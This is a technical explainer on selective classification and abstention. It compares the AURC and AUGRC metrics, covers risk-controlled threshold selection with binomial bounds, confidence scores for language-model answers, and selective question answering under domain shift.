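Confident errors also have a large effect on AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) works out how much each error adds. A wrong answer at position t in the ranking contributes 1/t to the selective risk when it is released, 1/(t + 1) after the next answer, and so on down to 1/n when all n answers have been released. In a list of ten, an error at the top adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error at the bottom adds 0.01. In the ten-answer example, which has four errors, the one in fourth place accounts for 58% of the AURC.

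One consequence is that AURC can prefer a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues show this with lists of twenty predictions, but ten are enough. Compare three systems, each with its answers sorted by confidence:

| System | Positions of wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| B | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
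| C | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

A and B have the same accuracy and rank their answers equally well by AUROC, but A's AURC is twice B's. C is less accurate than A and ranks its answers worse, yet has a better AURC.

The last column is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers released divided by the number of all inputs, whether answered or not. It is the same error rate that Chow plotted against the reject rate. An error now adds the same amount at every coverage at which the system releases it, so the top position in a list of ten weighs ten times as much as the bottom one, rather than 29 times. On a large test set,

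AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

where a is the model's accuracy. Better accuracy or better ranking always lowers the result if the other stays the same. The formula also gives the measure a simple interpretation. If someone picks an input at random and sets the threshold at the score of another random input, AUGRC is the probability that the system releases a wrong answer to the first.

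When no two scores are tied, the measure equals a loss function that Franc and colleagues had already used to train confidence scores. They chose this loss as a stand-in for AURC because it compares answers in pairs and is easier to optimize.

The choice between the two areas affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. They checked the rankings on 500 resampled versions of each test set, so chance differences in the test data probably do not explain the changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, AURC favoured a system that was less accurate and ranked its predictions less well. Four confident errors, out of the other system's 446, raised its curve sharply at low coverage. The pictures behind such errors were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so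 AURC may have penalized the system partly for mistakes in the dataset.

A changed ranking doesn't show which measure is right, though. AURC averages errors per answer given, while AUGRC averages errors per question asked. AUGRC therefore gives low coverages little weight, because few answers are given there, but someone who plans to release only the most confident 5% of answers has good reason to worry about an error among them. For comparing methods in general, AUGRC still seems the better default, mainly because improving accuracy or the confidence ranking can never worsen a system's score. When the intended coverage is known, the risk at that coverage is more informative than either area.

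### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Any change that preserves the order, such as cubing each probability, leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. For example, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, convert softmax probabilities to log-odds to make the distributions easier to plot, which does not affect their curves.

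Such a change breaks calibration. In the example with two normal distributions, a system that knows the true probabilities but reports their cubes would report 0.73 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right. If a user with a rejection cost of 0.2 applies Chow's threshold of 0.8 to the reported values, the system accepts only answers with a true probability of at least 0.93. It rejects 60% of cases instead of 33%, and the average cost rises from 0.112 to 0.131. The AURC is identical for both versions, so it does not reflect this increase.

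Conversely, a model that always reports its average accuracy, as with the constant score of 0.6 described earlier, is calibrated but cannot rank its answers. All the answers are tied, so a threshold accepts all of them or none, and answering only half the questions means choosing them at random. The expected AURC is then 0.4, compared with 0.189 for the ten-answer ranking.

An engineer can repair the cubed scores by using labelled examples to measure how often answers at each reported confidence are right, then replacing each score with that measured accuracy. No remapping can help the constant score, because it contains no information about which answers are wrong. Poor ranking is therefore usually a more serious defect for selective prediction than poor calibration.

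### What an average curve hides

A falling risk-coverage curve shows that abstention helps on average. Jones and colleagues tested whether it also helps the groups on which a model does worst, using five datasets in which models are known to rely on a misleading cue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to identify blond hair, and the cue is gender, because most blond people in the data are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In a set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect fluid around the lung, and the cue is a support device, such as the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it. The model can easily miss patients who have fluid but no device, and they are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

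The other datasets contain online comments, images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and pairs of sentences. Each combination of label and cue forms a group. The models were standard image and text networks trained for average accuracy, with no information about the groups. Jones and colleagues then lowered coverage, using maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, and tracked accuracy in each group.

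Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, cutting average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On the bird, X-ray and comment datasets, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system abstained more, so the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident.

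To test whether the gap widened only because some groups started out with more errors, Jones and colleagues built a reference that releases as many right and wrong answers as the real system at every threshold, but picks them at random without regard to group. Its average curve is therefore the same. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference on the worst groups. A second confidence score, based on how much a network's output varies when parts of it are randomly switched off, gave similar results.

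Their explanation uses the margin of an answer, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold τ on the confidence removes all answers with margins between −τ and τ. For a broad family of symmetric, roughly bell-shaped margin distributions, they proved that raising the threshold improves accuracy if accuracy was at least 50% to begin with, and lowers it otherwise.

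Suppose that 90% of inputs have normally distributed margins with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other 10% have the same distribution shifted to a mean of −0.25. Abstaining whenever the confidence is below 1 has these effects:

| | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy after abstaining | Coverage after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 80% | 91% | 50% |
| Majority | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Minority | 40% | 32% | 33% |

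The system abstains more often on the minority group, yet its accuracy on the minority examples it does answer still falls. If it had given the same total numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group, accuracy on the minority would have risen to about 65%. The average curve looks like a success and shows none of this.

Jones and colleagues picked datasets on which models were already known to fail some groups, so their experiments show that abstention can widen gaps between groups, but not how often it does so in deployed systems. The groups also depend on the true label, which the system does not have. If a photograph is so dark that a man's hair could be blond or brown, even a model with perfect probabilities will tend to predict brown, the more common colour, so its errors will be on blond men. Mislabelled data also affects the results. When accuracy in two sentence-pair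 groups dropped at very low coverage in a later experiment, the researchers checked the 20 most confident examples and found that 17 had wrong labels.

That experiment also tested group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) as a remedy. Group DRO trains a model to reduce the loss of whichever group is currently worst, instead of the average loss. The resulting models had much more similar accuracies across groups at full coverage, and abstaining then improved the worst group on all five datasets, at a rate close to that of the group-blind reference. Small gaps remained on the birds and the X-rays. So the inequality came largely from the underlying model, and changing the threshold alone would not have removed it. However, group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which many datasets lack.

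## Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A hospital that accepts at most 2% errors could run its model on a labelled sample of scans and pick the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 2% of the released answers are wrong. On new scans, the error rate at that threshold will often exceed 2%. The error rate in a sample is only an estimate, and picking the lowest threshold that passes favours thresholds that passed by luck.

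Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, measured how often this happens. They ran two small open language models on a conversational dataset and a medical one, with a 15% limit on selective risk. They randomly split each dataset 100 times into a calibration set, used to choose the threshold, and a test set. The error rate on the test set exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits.

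In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a method for choosing the threshold, in the paper that brought selective classification to deep networks. The user sets a risk limit r* and a small failure probability δ, and the method looks for a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds r* with probability at most δ. It leaves the trained network unchanged, unlike later methods that train a network to answer and reject together.

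### Two confidence scores for a deep network

The method works with any confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two, one of which was the maximum softmax probability. They used it only to rank the answers, not as a true probability.

The second uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, normally during training. This method keeps dropout on after training and runs the same image through the network several times, with slightly different outputs each time. The variance of the output for the most probable class measures uncertainty, so the confidence score is minus that variance.

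On CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, the two scores gave nearly identical risk-coverage curves. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, dropout did worse. At 60% coverage, about 10% of the released answers were wrong with maximum softmax probability and more than 20% with dropout. The rest of the experiments therefore used only the softmax score.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

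Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, needs m labelled examples that the network did not train on. It works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle example, and count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. From these two counts, calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk, allowing a failure probability of δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
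4. If the bound is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining examples on that side. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 1,000 examples, this bisection takes ten steps. More recently, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applied the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

The bound in the third step comes from the binomial distribution. If a system accepts n answers and e of them are wrong, the bound is the value of b that solves

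Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than the solution, a sample this good would have a probability below δ. Later papers call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the statisticians who published it in 1934.

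When there are no errors, the equation shrinks to (1 − b)^n = δ. With 300 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, b is about 1.0%. Splitting δ over ten steps leaves 0.005 for each, and the bound rises to about 1.75%. The table shows how the bound for 300 accepted answers grows when δ = 0.05 has to cover more thresholds:

| Wrong answers among 300 | One threshold | Ten thresholds | 1,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
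| 0 | 1.0% | 1.75% | 3.2% |
| 3 (1%) | 2.6% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 15 (5%) | 7.6% | 9.2% | 11.7% |

Testing a hundred times as many thresholds less than doubles the bound, so overestimating the number of thresholds raises it only modestly. The choice of formula can matter more. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that many papers also use, gives 7.1% for 300 answers with no errors. Certifying a 1% limit requires 299 error-free answers with the exact bound and about 15,000 with Hoeffding's.

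Bisection can miss a suitable threshold because selective risk can go up and down as the threshold moves. In the ten-answer example, releasing four answers gives a risk of 25%, and releasing six gives 17%. With a 20% target, a search that tested the threshold for four answers would move to stricter thresholds and never try the one for six. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search may also end at a threshold that misses the target. The algorithm returns the bound along with the threshold, so the user can see when this happens.

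### Thresholds taken from the sample

The proof sketch for the algorithm treats each of the k thresholds as if it were fixed before seeing the data. For a fixed threshold, the accepted examples are independent draws from the inputs above it, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution and the bound holds. But the algorithm takes its thresholds from the scores in the sample and uses the errors it has counted so far to choose which one to try next. With 1,000 examples, it tests only ten thresholds, but chance in the sample affects which ten it selects from about 1,000 it could have reached. It is not clear that dividing δ by ten is enough to correct for this selection.

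The gap is probably small in practice. Neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same examples, so their bounds tend to hold or fail together. Still, a guarantee should not depend on this, and later papers avoid the problem in several ways.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies image classification, fixes a grid of thresholds before using any calibration labels and makes all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The user can therefore pick any threshold after seeing the results. The same bounds can also be used unchanged for several risk limits.

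*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which filters answers to mathematics problems with a formal proof checker, also uses such a grid. As an alternative, it describes choosing the rule on one part of the data and certifying it on another. Only one threshold then needs a bound, so δ doesn't have to be divided among several, but fewer examples are left for certification. If half of the 300 error-free answers are used to choose the threshold, the other 150 give a bound of 2.0%.

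*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) separately bounds the share of inputs that the system accepts and the rate of released errors, then combines the two bounds. The bound on the accepted share holds for every possible threshold at once, including one taken from the sample.

### The 2017 results

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001. They chose thresholds using half of each dataset's standard validation images (about 5,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet) and tested them on the other half. They used two established network designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the "top-5" version of ImageNet, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

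| Task | Network | Risk limit | Test coverage | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | VGG-16 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.79% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

Their main result was a guarantee of at most 2% top-5 error on ImageNet, with 99.9% confidence, at almost 60% coverage. The test error stayed within every limit they tried. Coverage depended heavily on the difficulty of the task and on the network. With the same 2% limit on top-5 ImageNet error, ResNet-50's coverage was about 6 percentage points higher than VGG-16's.

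However, the reported bounds are tighter than the formula allows. For the 1% error limit on CIFAR-10, the chosen threshold accepted 3,911 of the 5,000 calibration images, with about 31 errors. With δ = 0.001 split across 13 steps, the binomial formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. For the headline ImageNet result, it gives about 2.3% rather than 2%. If the true error rate on CIFAR-10 were exactly 1%, a sample of this size would have 31 or fewer errors about one time in nine. The coverage and test errors are still good evidence that the thresholds worked, but the reported counts don't support the 99.9% confidence.

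### Confidence scores for generated text

None of the arithmetic depends on images, so it also works for a language model if each generated answer has a score and can be labeled right or wrong.

The simplest score is the sequence log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Because this sum penalizes long answers, some systems divide it by the number of tokens. In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' experiments, dividing by length never improved on the plain sum.

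To compute P(True), the program shows the model its own answer in a second query and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same. Suppose seven of ten samples name Paris in various phrasings, two name Lyon and one names Marseille. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80, compared with 0 if all ten had named Paris. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so the system answers only when the entropy is below a threshold.

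A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes before its output, to predict whether the answer is right. It adds little computation, but an engineer needs labelled answers to train it and access to the hidden states.

The guarantee holds even if the score ranks answers poorly, but coverage is lower. For Llama-3.1-8B on the conversational dataset, Lin and Dong compared semantic entropy with a variant that gives more weight to important words. The variant ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.69. Under the same 15% limit, the system could answer 43% of the questions with the variant and 39% with ordinary semantic entropy.

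### Wrong answers among all questions

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues developed conformal abstention, which gives language models a different kind of guarantee. Their system generates an answer with Google's Gemini Pro, samples ten more, and prompts the model to count how many of them agree with the first. It abstains when the count is below a threshold.

To set the threshold, they count an error only when the system answers and is wrong. With n calibration questions and a limit α, they choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

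(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% limit, for example, the system may release at most nine wrong answers on those questions. The added 1 assumes that the system will also release a wrong answer to the next question. If the next question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. At most ten of the 100 can be released errors, so the chance that the system releases a wrong answer to the next question is at most 10%.

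This guarantee is an average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. The guarantee also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system leaves unanswered. This is the error rate that Chow plotted, and it equals coverage times selective risk. For example, a system that answers 20% of questions and gets 30% of those answers wrong satisfies a 10% limit, because it makes errors on only 6% of all questions.

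A useless confidence score can satisfy such a limit too. If a model that is wrong 40% of the time abstains at random on three questions out of four, its errors fall to 10% of all questions, but 40% of its answers are still wrong. The limit suits an operator who must cap the total number of errors, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the selective risk.

In the experiments, the error rate among answered questions could be much higher than the rate over all questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the system had a 10% limit and 800 calibration questions. It was wrong on 7.1% of all questions, but it answered only 34.7% of them, and about 20% of those answers were wrong. With plain log-probability, it answered more questions, and about 14% of its answers were wrong.

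The version in the experiment used an expected number of matches, which can be a fraction. When the system counted matches as whole numbers, it abstained on every question because no threshold met the limit. So even if it had answered only when all ten samples agreed, it would have been wrong on roughly 10% of all questions or more, since agreement cannot reveal an error that the model makes in every sample.

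Agreement worked clearly better than log-probability on a second dataset, Temporal Sequences, where the model often wrote long answers. With a 5% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 33% of questions when it used expected matches and on 61% when it used log-probability, with similar error rates.

A program marked each of these answers right or wrong, and the guarantee covers only what that program counts as an error. For Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the language model itself as the judge. They checked its judgments on 100 answers by hand and found four mistakes. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one on average, which is as large as the 5% limit itself.

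### A confidence interval for selective risk

The rule for conformal abstention does not carry over to selective risk. The rule's proof relies on the fact that raising the threshold never increases the number of released errors. Selective risk can increase, however, because a higher threshold may withhold correct answers. Researchers have therefore returned to the binomial bound for finite calibration sets.

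Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) applied it to language and vision-language models in *COIN*. Dong and Shinnou (2026) use much the same method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, where they call it confidence-interval calibration (CIC). For each candidate threshold, CIC counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculates an upper bound on the selective risk. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, it chooses the one with the highest coverage. If there are none, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

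Dong and Shinnou prove the guarantee for a grid of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at level δ/K. But the algorithm they ran takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and tests each at the full level δ. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe one it checks, which happens with probability at most δ, so δ doesn't need to be split.

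Their printed algorithm, however, checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes, instead of stopping at the first failure. This gives a threshold with too high an error rate more chances to pass by luck. Stopping at the first failure would not work either if the sequence began with only the most confident answer, because at δ = 0.05 one right answer gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate. For a 10% limit, the sequence would have to begin at a threshold that accepts at least 29 answers.

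The shortcut seems to do little harm when the data are well behaved. Lin and Dong's comparison included the exact binomial bound as used in COIN, which also applies the full δ at each threshold. With δ = 0.05, the test error exceeded the 15% limit in 1% to 3% of splits, compared with 61% to 72% for thresholds without a safety margin. The bound reduced coverage by 12 to 20 percentage points, for example from 56% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B on the conversational dataset.

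Lin and Dong proposed a compromise that lets the model answer more questions but gives a weaker guarantee. Their method scores each released wrong answer as 1 − α and each released right answer as −α, so the average is at most 0 exactly when selective risk is at most α. It requires this to hold, with a small correction, at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one in the calibration set. The guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, and the test error exceeded 15% in 7% to 14% of splits.

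Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with seven open models, again over 100 random splits. Qwen2.5-7B got 21% of the questions wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. With the exact bound and a 10% limit, the model answered 77% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong on average. A 5% limit reduced coverage to 57% and the error rate to 4.3%. With Hoeffding's bound, CIC found no threshold for the 5% limit in 89 of the 100 splits.

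Results need more caution when a model can barely meet the error limit, because a sample that appears to show it meets the limit may well do so by chance. Vicuna-13B gets 35% of the questions wrong, and with a 5% limit CIC found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits. The average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. Under the theorem, a split without a threshold counts as a success. At δ = 0.05, five bad thresholds in 100 splits would therefore be consistent with the guarantee, even though they would be over a third of the 14 that CIC found.

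### When calibration and use differ

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the future inputs come from the same source. Repeated random splits test only whether the calculation works when this assumption holds, because shuffling a single dataset makes it true by construction. Lin and Dong leave data that changes after calibration to future work.

A change in the mix of questions is enough to break a guarantee. Suppose a system answers 90% of routine questions and gets 2% of those answers wrong. It answers 50% of hard questions and gets 20% of those wrong. If 90% of the calibration questions are routine and the rest are hard, the system answers 86% of them overall, and 3.0% of its answers are wrong. With 1,000 calibration questions and a threshold fixed in advance, the exact upper bound on the error rate at δ = 0.05 is about 4.2%, which is within a 5% limit.

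Now suppose that only half the questions are routine once the system is in use. The system answers 70% of them, and 8.4% of its answers are wrong, even though the model is the same and neither kind of question has become harder. More calibration data from the old mixture would not have helped, since it would only have brought the bound closer to 3%. The limit on wrong answers among all questions does not protect against this change either, because that rate rises from 2.6% to 5.9%.

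In this example the operator would be warned by the rise in the abstention rate from 14% to 30%, since counting abstentions doesn't require labels. The operator would get no such warning if the model answered the new questions confidently but wrongly, as has happened in experiments on question answering.

The system must also stay the same. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* covers a frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to the final selection. A new prompt or model version could change both the answers and their scores, so it requires a new calibration. Calibrating on a fresh sample of the inputs the system now receives restores the guarantee, but someone has to label the answers. For a 1% error limit at δ = 0.05, they must label at least 299 accepted answers if none is wrong, and about 770 if three are.

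## Selective question answering under domain shift

Developers can recalibrate a system on fresh labels only if they can get them, and users will ask a deployed system kinds of questions that nobody collected in advance. Researchers in question answering took up this problem fairly late. Their systems had already been abstaining for years, but mostly on questions similar to those used to build them.

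### Quiz shows and shared tasks

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system found hundreds of candidate answers to a clue and scored them with more than 50 programs. One of these compared dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, it ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, in favour of Cervantes. A model trained on questions with known answers then combined the scores into an estimated probability that the best candidate was right.

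The team tracked the share of clues Watson attempted (coverage) and the share of those it got right (one minus selective risk). At 70% coverage, Watson got about 70% of the clues it attempted right at the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010.

A wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* loses as much as a right one earns, which in the exam formula means an error penalty of 1 and a confidence threshold of 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, report that the default threshold was near 50%. But staying silent gives an opponent the chance to score, and their simulations favoured a threshold below 50% for the first attempt at a clue. The best threshold also depended on the state of the game. On the last clue before the final round, a player with slightly less than half the leader's score may have to buzz at any confidence to avoid certain defeat,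 while a player with slightly more than half may do best never to buzz.

Organizers of research competitions also had to put a value on silence. In ResPubliQA (2009), a shared task on European legislation, systems had to find a paragraph that answered a question, and they could leave questions unanswered. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, used its 500 questions to test a new score. They objected to the simple scheme of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for an error, because it treats every blank as half a right answer, however good or bad the system is. Their measure, c@1, gives each blank a credit equal to the system's share of right answers:

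c@1 = (right + blanks × right/n) / n

where n is the number of questions. One Romanian system had 237 right answers, 156 wrong ones and 107 blanks, which gives a c@1 of 0.58. Another had 236 right, 264 wrong and no blanks, and scored 0.47. Plain accuracy would have put them level.

Under c@1, answering one more question raises the expected score if the probability of being right exceeds a threshold of right/(n + blanks), which is 39% for the system with 107 blanks. A system that answers everything and gets 10% right would gain from any guess with more than a 10% chance of being right. So c@1 penalizes errors least in the weakest systems, although a user's loss from a wrong answer presumably doesn't depend on how often the system is right elsewhere.

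Quizbowl is another trivia game, in which players hear a question word by word, with the hardest clues first, and may interrupt at any point to answer. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, combined a guesser, which updates its answer as the clues arrive, with a buzzer, which decides when to give that answer. Their simplest buzzer applied a threshold to the guesser's top score, but that score was often higher than the guess's actual chance of being right. They therefore trained small neural networks on the ten highest scores, the gaps between them and their changes since earlier words. When the top guess keeps changing from one unrelated answer to another, even a high score is little evidence that the guess is right.

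On validation questions, the better of the two learned buzzers had an estimated 30% chance of beating an average human player to the right answer. A perfect buzzer would have had a 50% chance, and the threshold had a 1% chance. The threshold's result is surprisingly low, since Rodriguez and colleagues had tuned it on separate data. It buzzed far too early, and a stricter threshold would presumably have done better, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of learning when to buzz.

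In 2008 the software built by Watson's developers got more than half of the *Jeopardy!* clues right but only about 35% of the questions from TREC, an evaluation with a much simpler style of question. Accuracy on TREC rose above 60% after the team added components built for it and retrained the final ranking and confidence model on TREC questions, but this remedy requires examples from the new domain.

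### Preparing for unknown questions with known ones

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, asked what a developer can do without such examples. Their setup has three distributions of questions. The source distribution provides the large training set for the question-answering model. The unknown out-of-domain distribution provides questions that the developer sees only at test time. The known out-of-domain distribution provides a small sample of some other unfamiliar kind of question, which the developer can collect beforehand. The test set mixes source questions with unknown ones:

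p_test = α × p_source + (1 − α) × q_unknown

The main experiments use α = ½ to represent users who only sometimes ask the kind of question the model was trained to answer.

The source dataset was SQuAD, in which each question comes with a Wikipedia passage and the answer is a stretch of text from that passage. The model was BERT-base, a language model Google released in 2018, further trained on SQuAD to give every possible stretch a probability and return the most probable one. Five datasets in the same format served as outside data: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA (trivia questions), SearchQA (*Jeopardy!* clues), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and Natural Questions (search-engine queries). The main results are averages over the 20 ways to choose one of these as the known set and another as the unknown set. The questions are all meant to be answerable from their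 passages, since recognizing unanswerable ones proved to be a different task.

BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 48% on four of the outside datasets, and 18% on SearchQA. Its accuracy averaged 39% outside SQuAD and 60% on the mixture. A system that abstained on every unfamiliar question would therefore withhold many correct answers.

The proposed solution is a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it uses seven features: passage length, answer length and the five highest probabilities in BERT's softmax output. It trains on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 known outside questions, each labelled by whether BERT answered it correctly. Another 800 questions are for tuning its settings. The calibrator's output replaces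 maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, but BERT's answers stay the same.

In one important comparison, the calibrator learned from the same number of examples, all from SQuAD. In the other, the known outside questions were added to BERT's own training set, and maximum softmax probability remained the confidence score. The table also includes results with dropout. AURC is in percentage points.

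| Confidence score | BERT's training data | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | SQuAD | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | SQuAD + known outside data | 51.8% | 22.8% | 19.6 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD + known outside data | SQuAD | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
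| Mean over 30 dropout runs | SQuAD | 57.5% | 29.6% | 18.4 |
| Calibrator with dropout, SQuAD + known outside data | SQuAD | 60.0% | 35.0% | 17.3 |
| Perfect ranking | SQuAD | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

The last row follows from BERT's 59.9% accuracy on the mixture. With a perfect ranking, the model gives all its right answers first, then adds wrong ones until they make up a fifth of the answers given, so coverage is 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%.

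At 80% accuracy, the calibrator trained with outside data answered 7.8 percentage points more questions than maximum softmax probability. But a calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained 5.4 points, so the outside data, the distinctive part of the method, added 2.4. For every amount of outside data that Kamath and colleagues tried, using it to train the calibrator helped more than adding it to BERT's training set.

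Averaging the probability of the original answer over 30 runs of each question through BERT with dropout on did slightly better than the calibrator without dropout. Adding dropout features to the calibrator gave the best result, and known outside data then added only 1.6 points of coverage at 80% accuracy. Dropout requires access to the model's internals and 30 times as much computation.

The variance across the 30 runs, which Geifman and El-Yaniv had used as a score for images, did very badly, with 24.5% coverage at 80% accuracy. One likely reason is that an answer with a probability near 0.1 in every run has low variance, so it counts as confident under this score.

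### Why one threshold admits the wrong questions

Among answers with a maximum softmax probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from outside. BERT was thus underconfident on SQuAD questions and overconfident on outside ones. The underconfidence arose because SQuAD has one accepted answer per question in training but several in testing. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer in testing, the probabilities matched the accuracy on SQuAD but were still too high on outside questions.

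If a rejection counts as 0.3 of an error, Chow's rule would release the SQuAD answers that score 0.6 and withhold the answers with the same score to questions from outside SQuAD. A threshold on the score has to release both groups or neither. Lowering the threshold to release more correct SQuAD answers also releases answers from the other group that are wrong more than half the time, and these soon use up the error allowance.

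The calibrator's extra coverage came from the familiar SQuAD questions, which make up half of the test set. Out of every 100 test questions, the system could answer about 30 from SQuAD and 19 from outside it at 80% accuracy using maximum softmax probability, compared with about 38 and 18 using the calibrator. Because the calibrator gave outside answers lower confidence, the system could use a less strict threshold and answer more SQuAD questions at the same overall accuracy.

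Users with unfamiliar questions gained little from the calibrator. Answers to out-of-domain questions were right 58% of the time with maximum softmax probability and 60% of the time with the calibrator, even though overall accuracy was 80% in both cases. With an overall accuracy target of 90%, the calibrator's out-of-domain answers were still only 72% right. These users could therefore infer very little about the answers they receive from a guarantee of average accuracy.

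The calibrator's inputs don't include the dataset a question comes from, but passage length strongly indicates it. Without that feature, coverage at 80% accuracy dropped from 56.1% to 51.7%, which erased more than half the improvement over maximum softmax probability. Longer passages also contain more possible wrong answers, so length may help predict errors directly. But if the calibrator uses length mainly to distinguish datasets, it could fail on a new domain whose passages are as long as SQuAD's.

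The softmax probabilities mattered even more. Removing all five reduced coverage to 24.6%, but removing just the highest reduced it only to 55.5%, presumably because the next four contain much the same information.

Recognizing the domain is not enough by itself. Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest on the same features to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used that prediction as the confidence score. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, well below that of maximum softmax probability. A perfect detector would have done better than both, because answering every SQuAD question and no others gives 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. But it could not reach 90% accuracy at any useful coverage, because it does not distinguish BERT's correct SQuAD answers from its incorrect ones.

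### When all the questions are of one kind

The calibrator had a large advantage over maximum softmax probability only when the test set contained both SQuAD and outside questions. Kamath and colleagues varied α, the share of SQuAD questions in the test set, from 0 to 1, and changed the calibrator's training data in the same proportion. At both extremes, the two methods had almost the same AURC.

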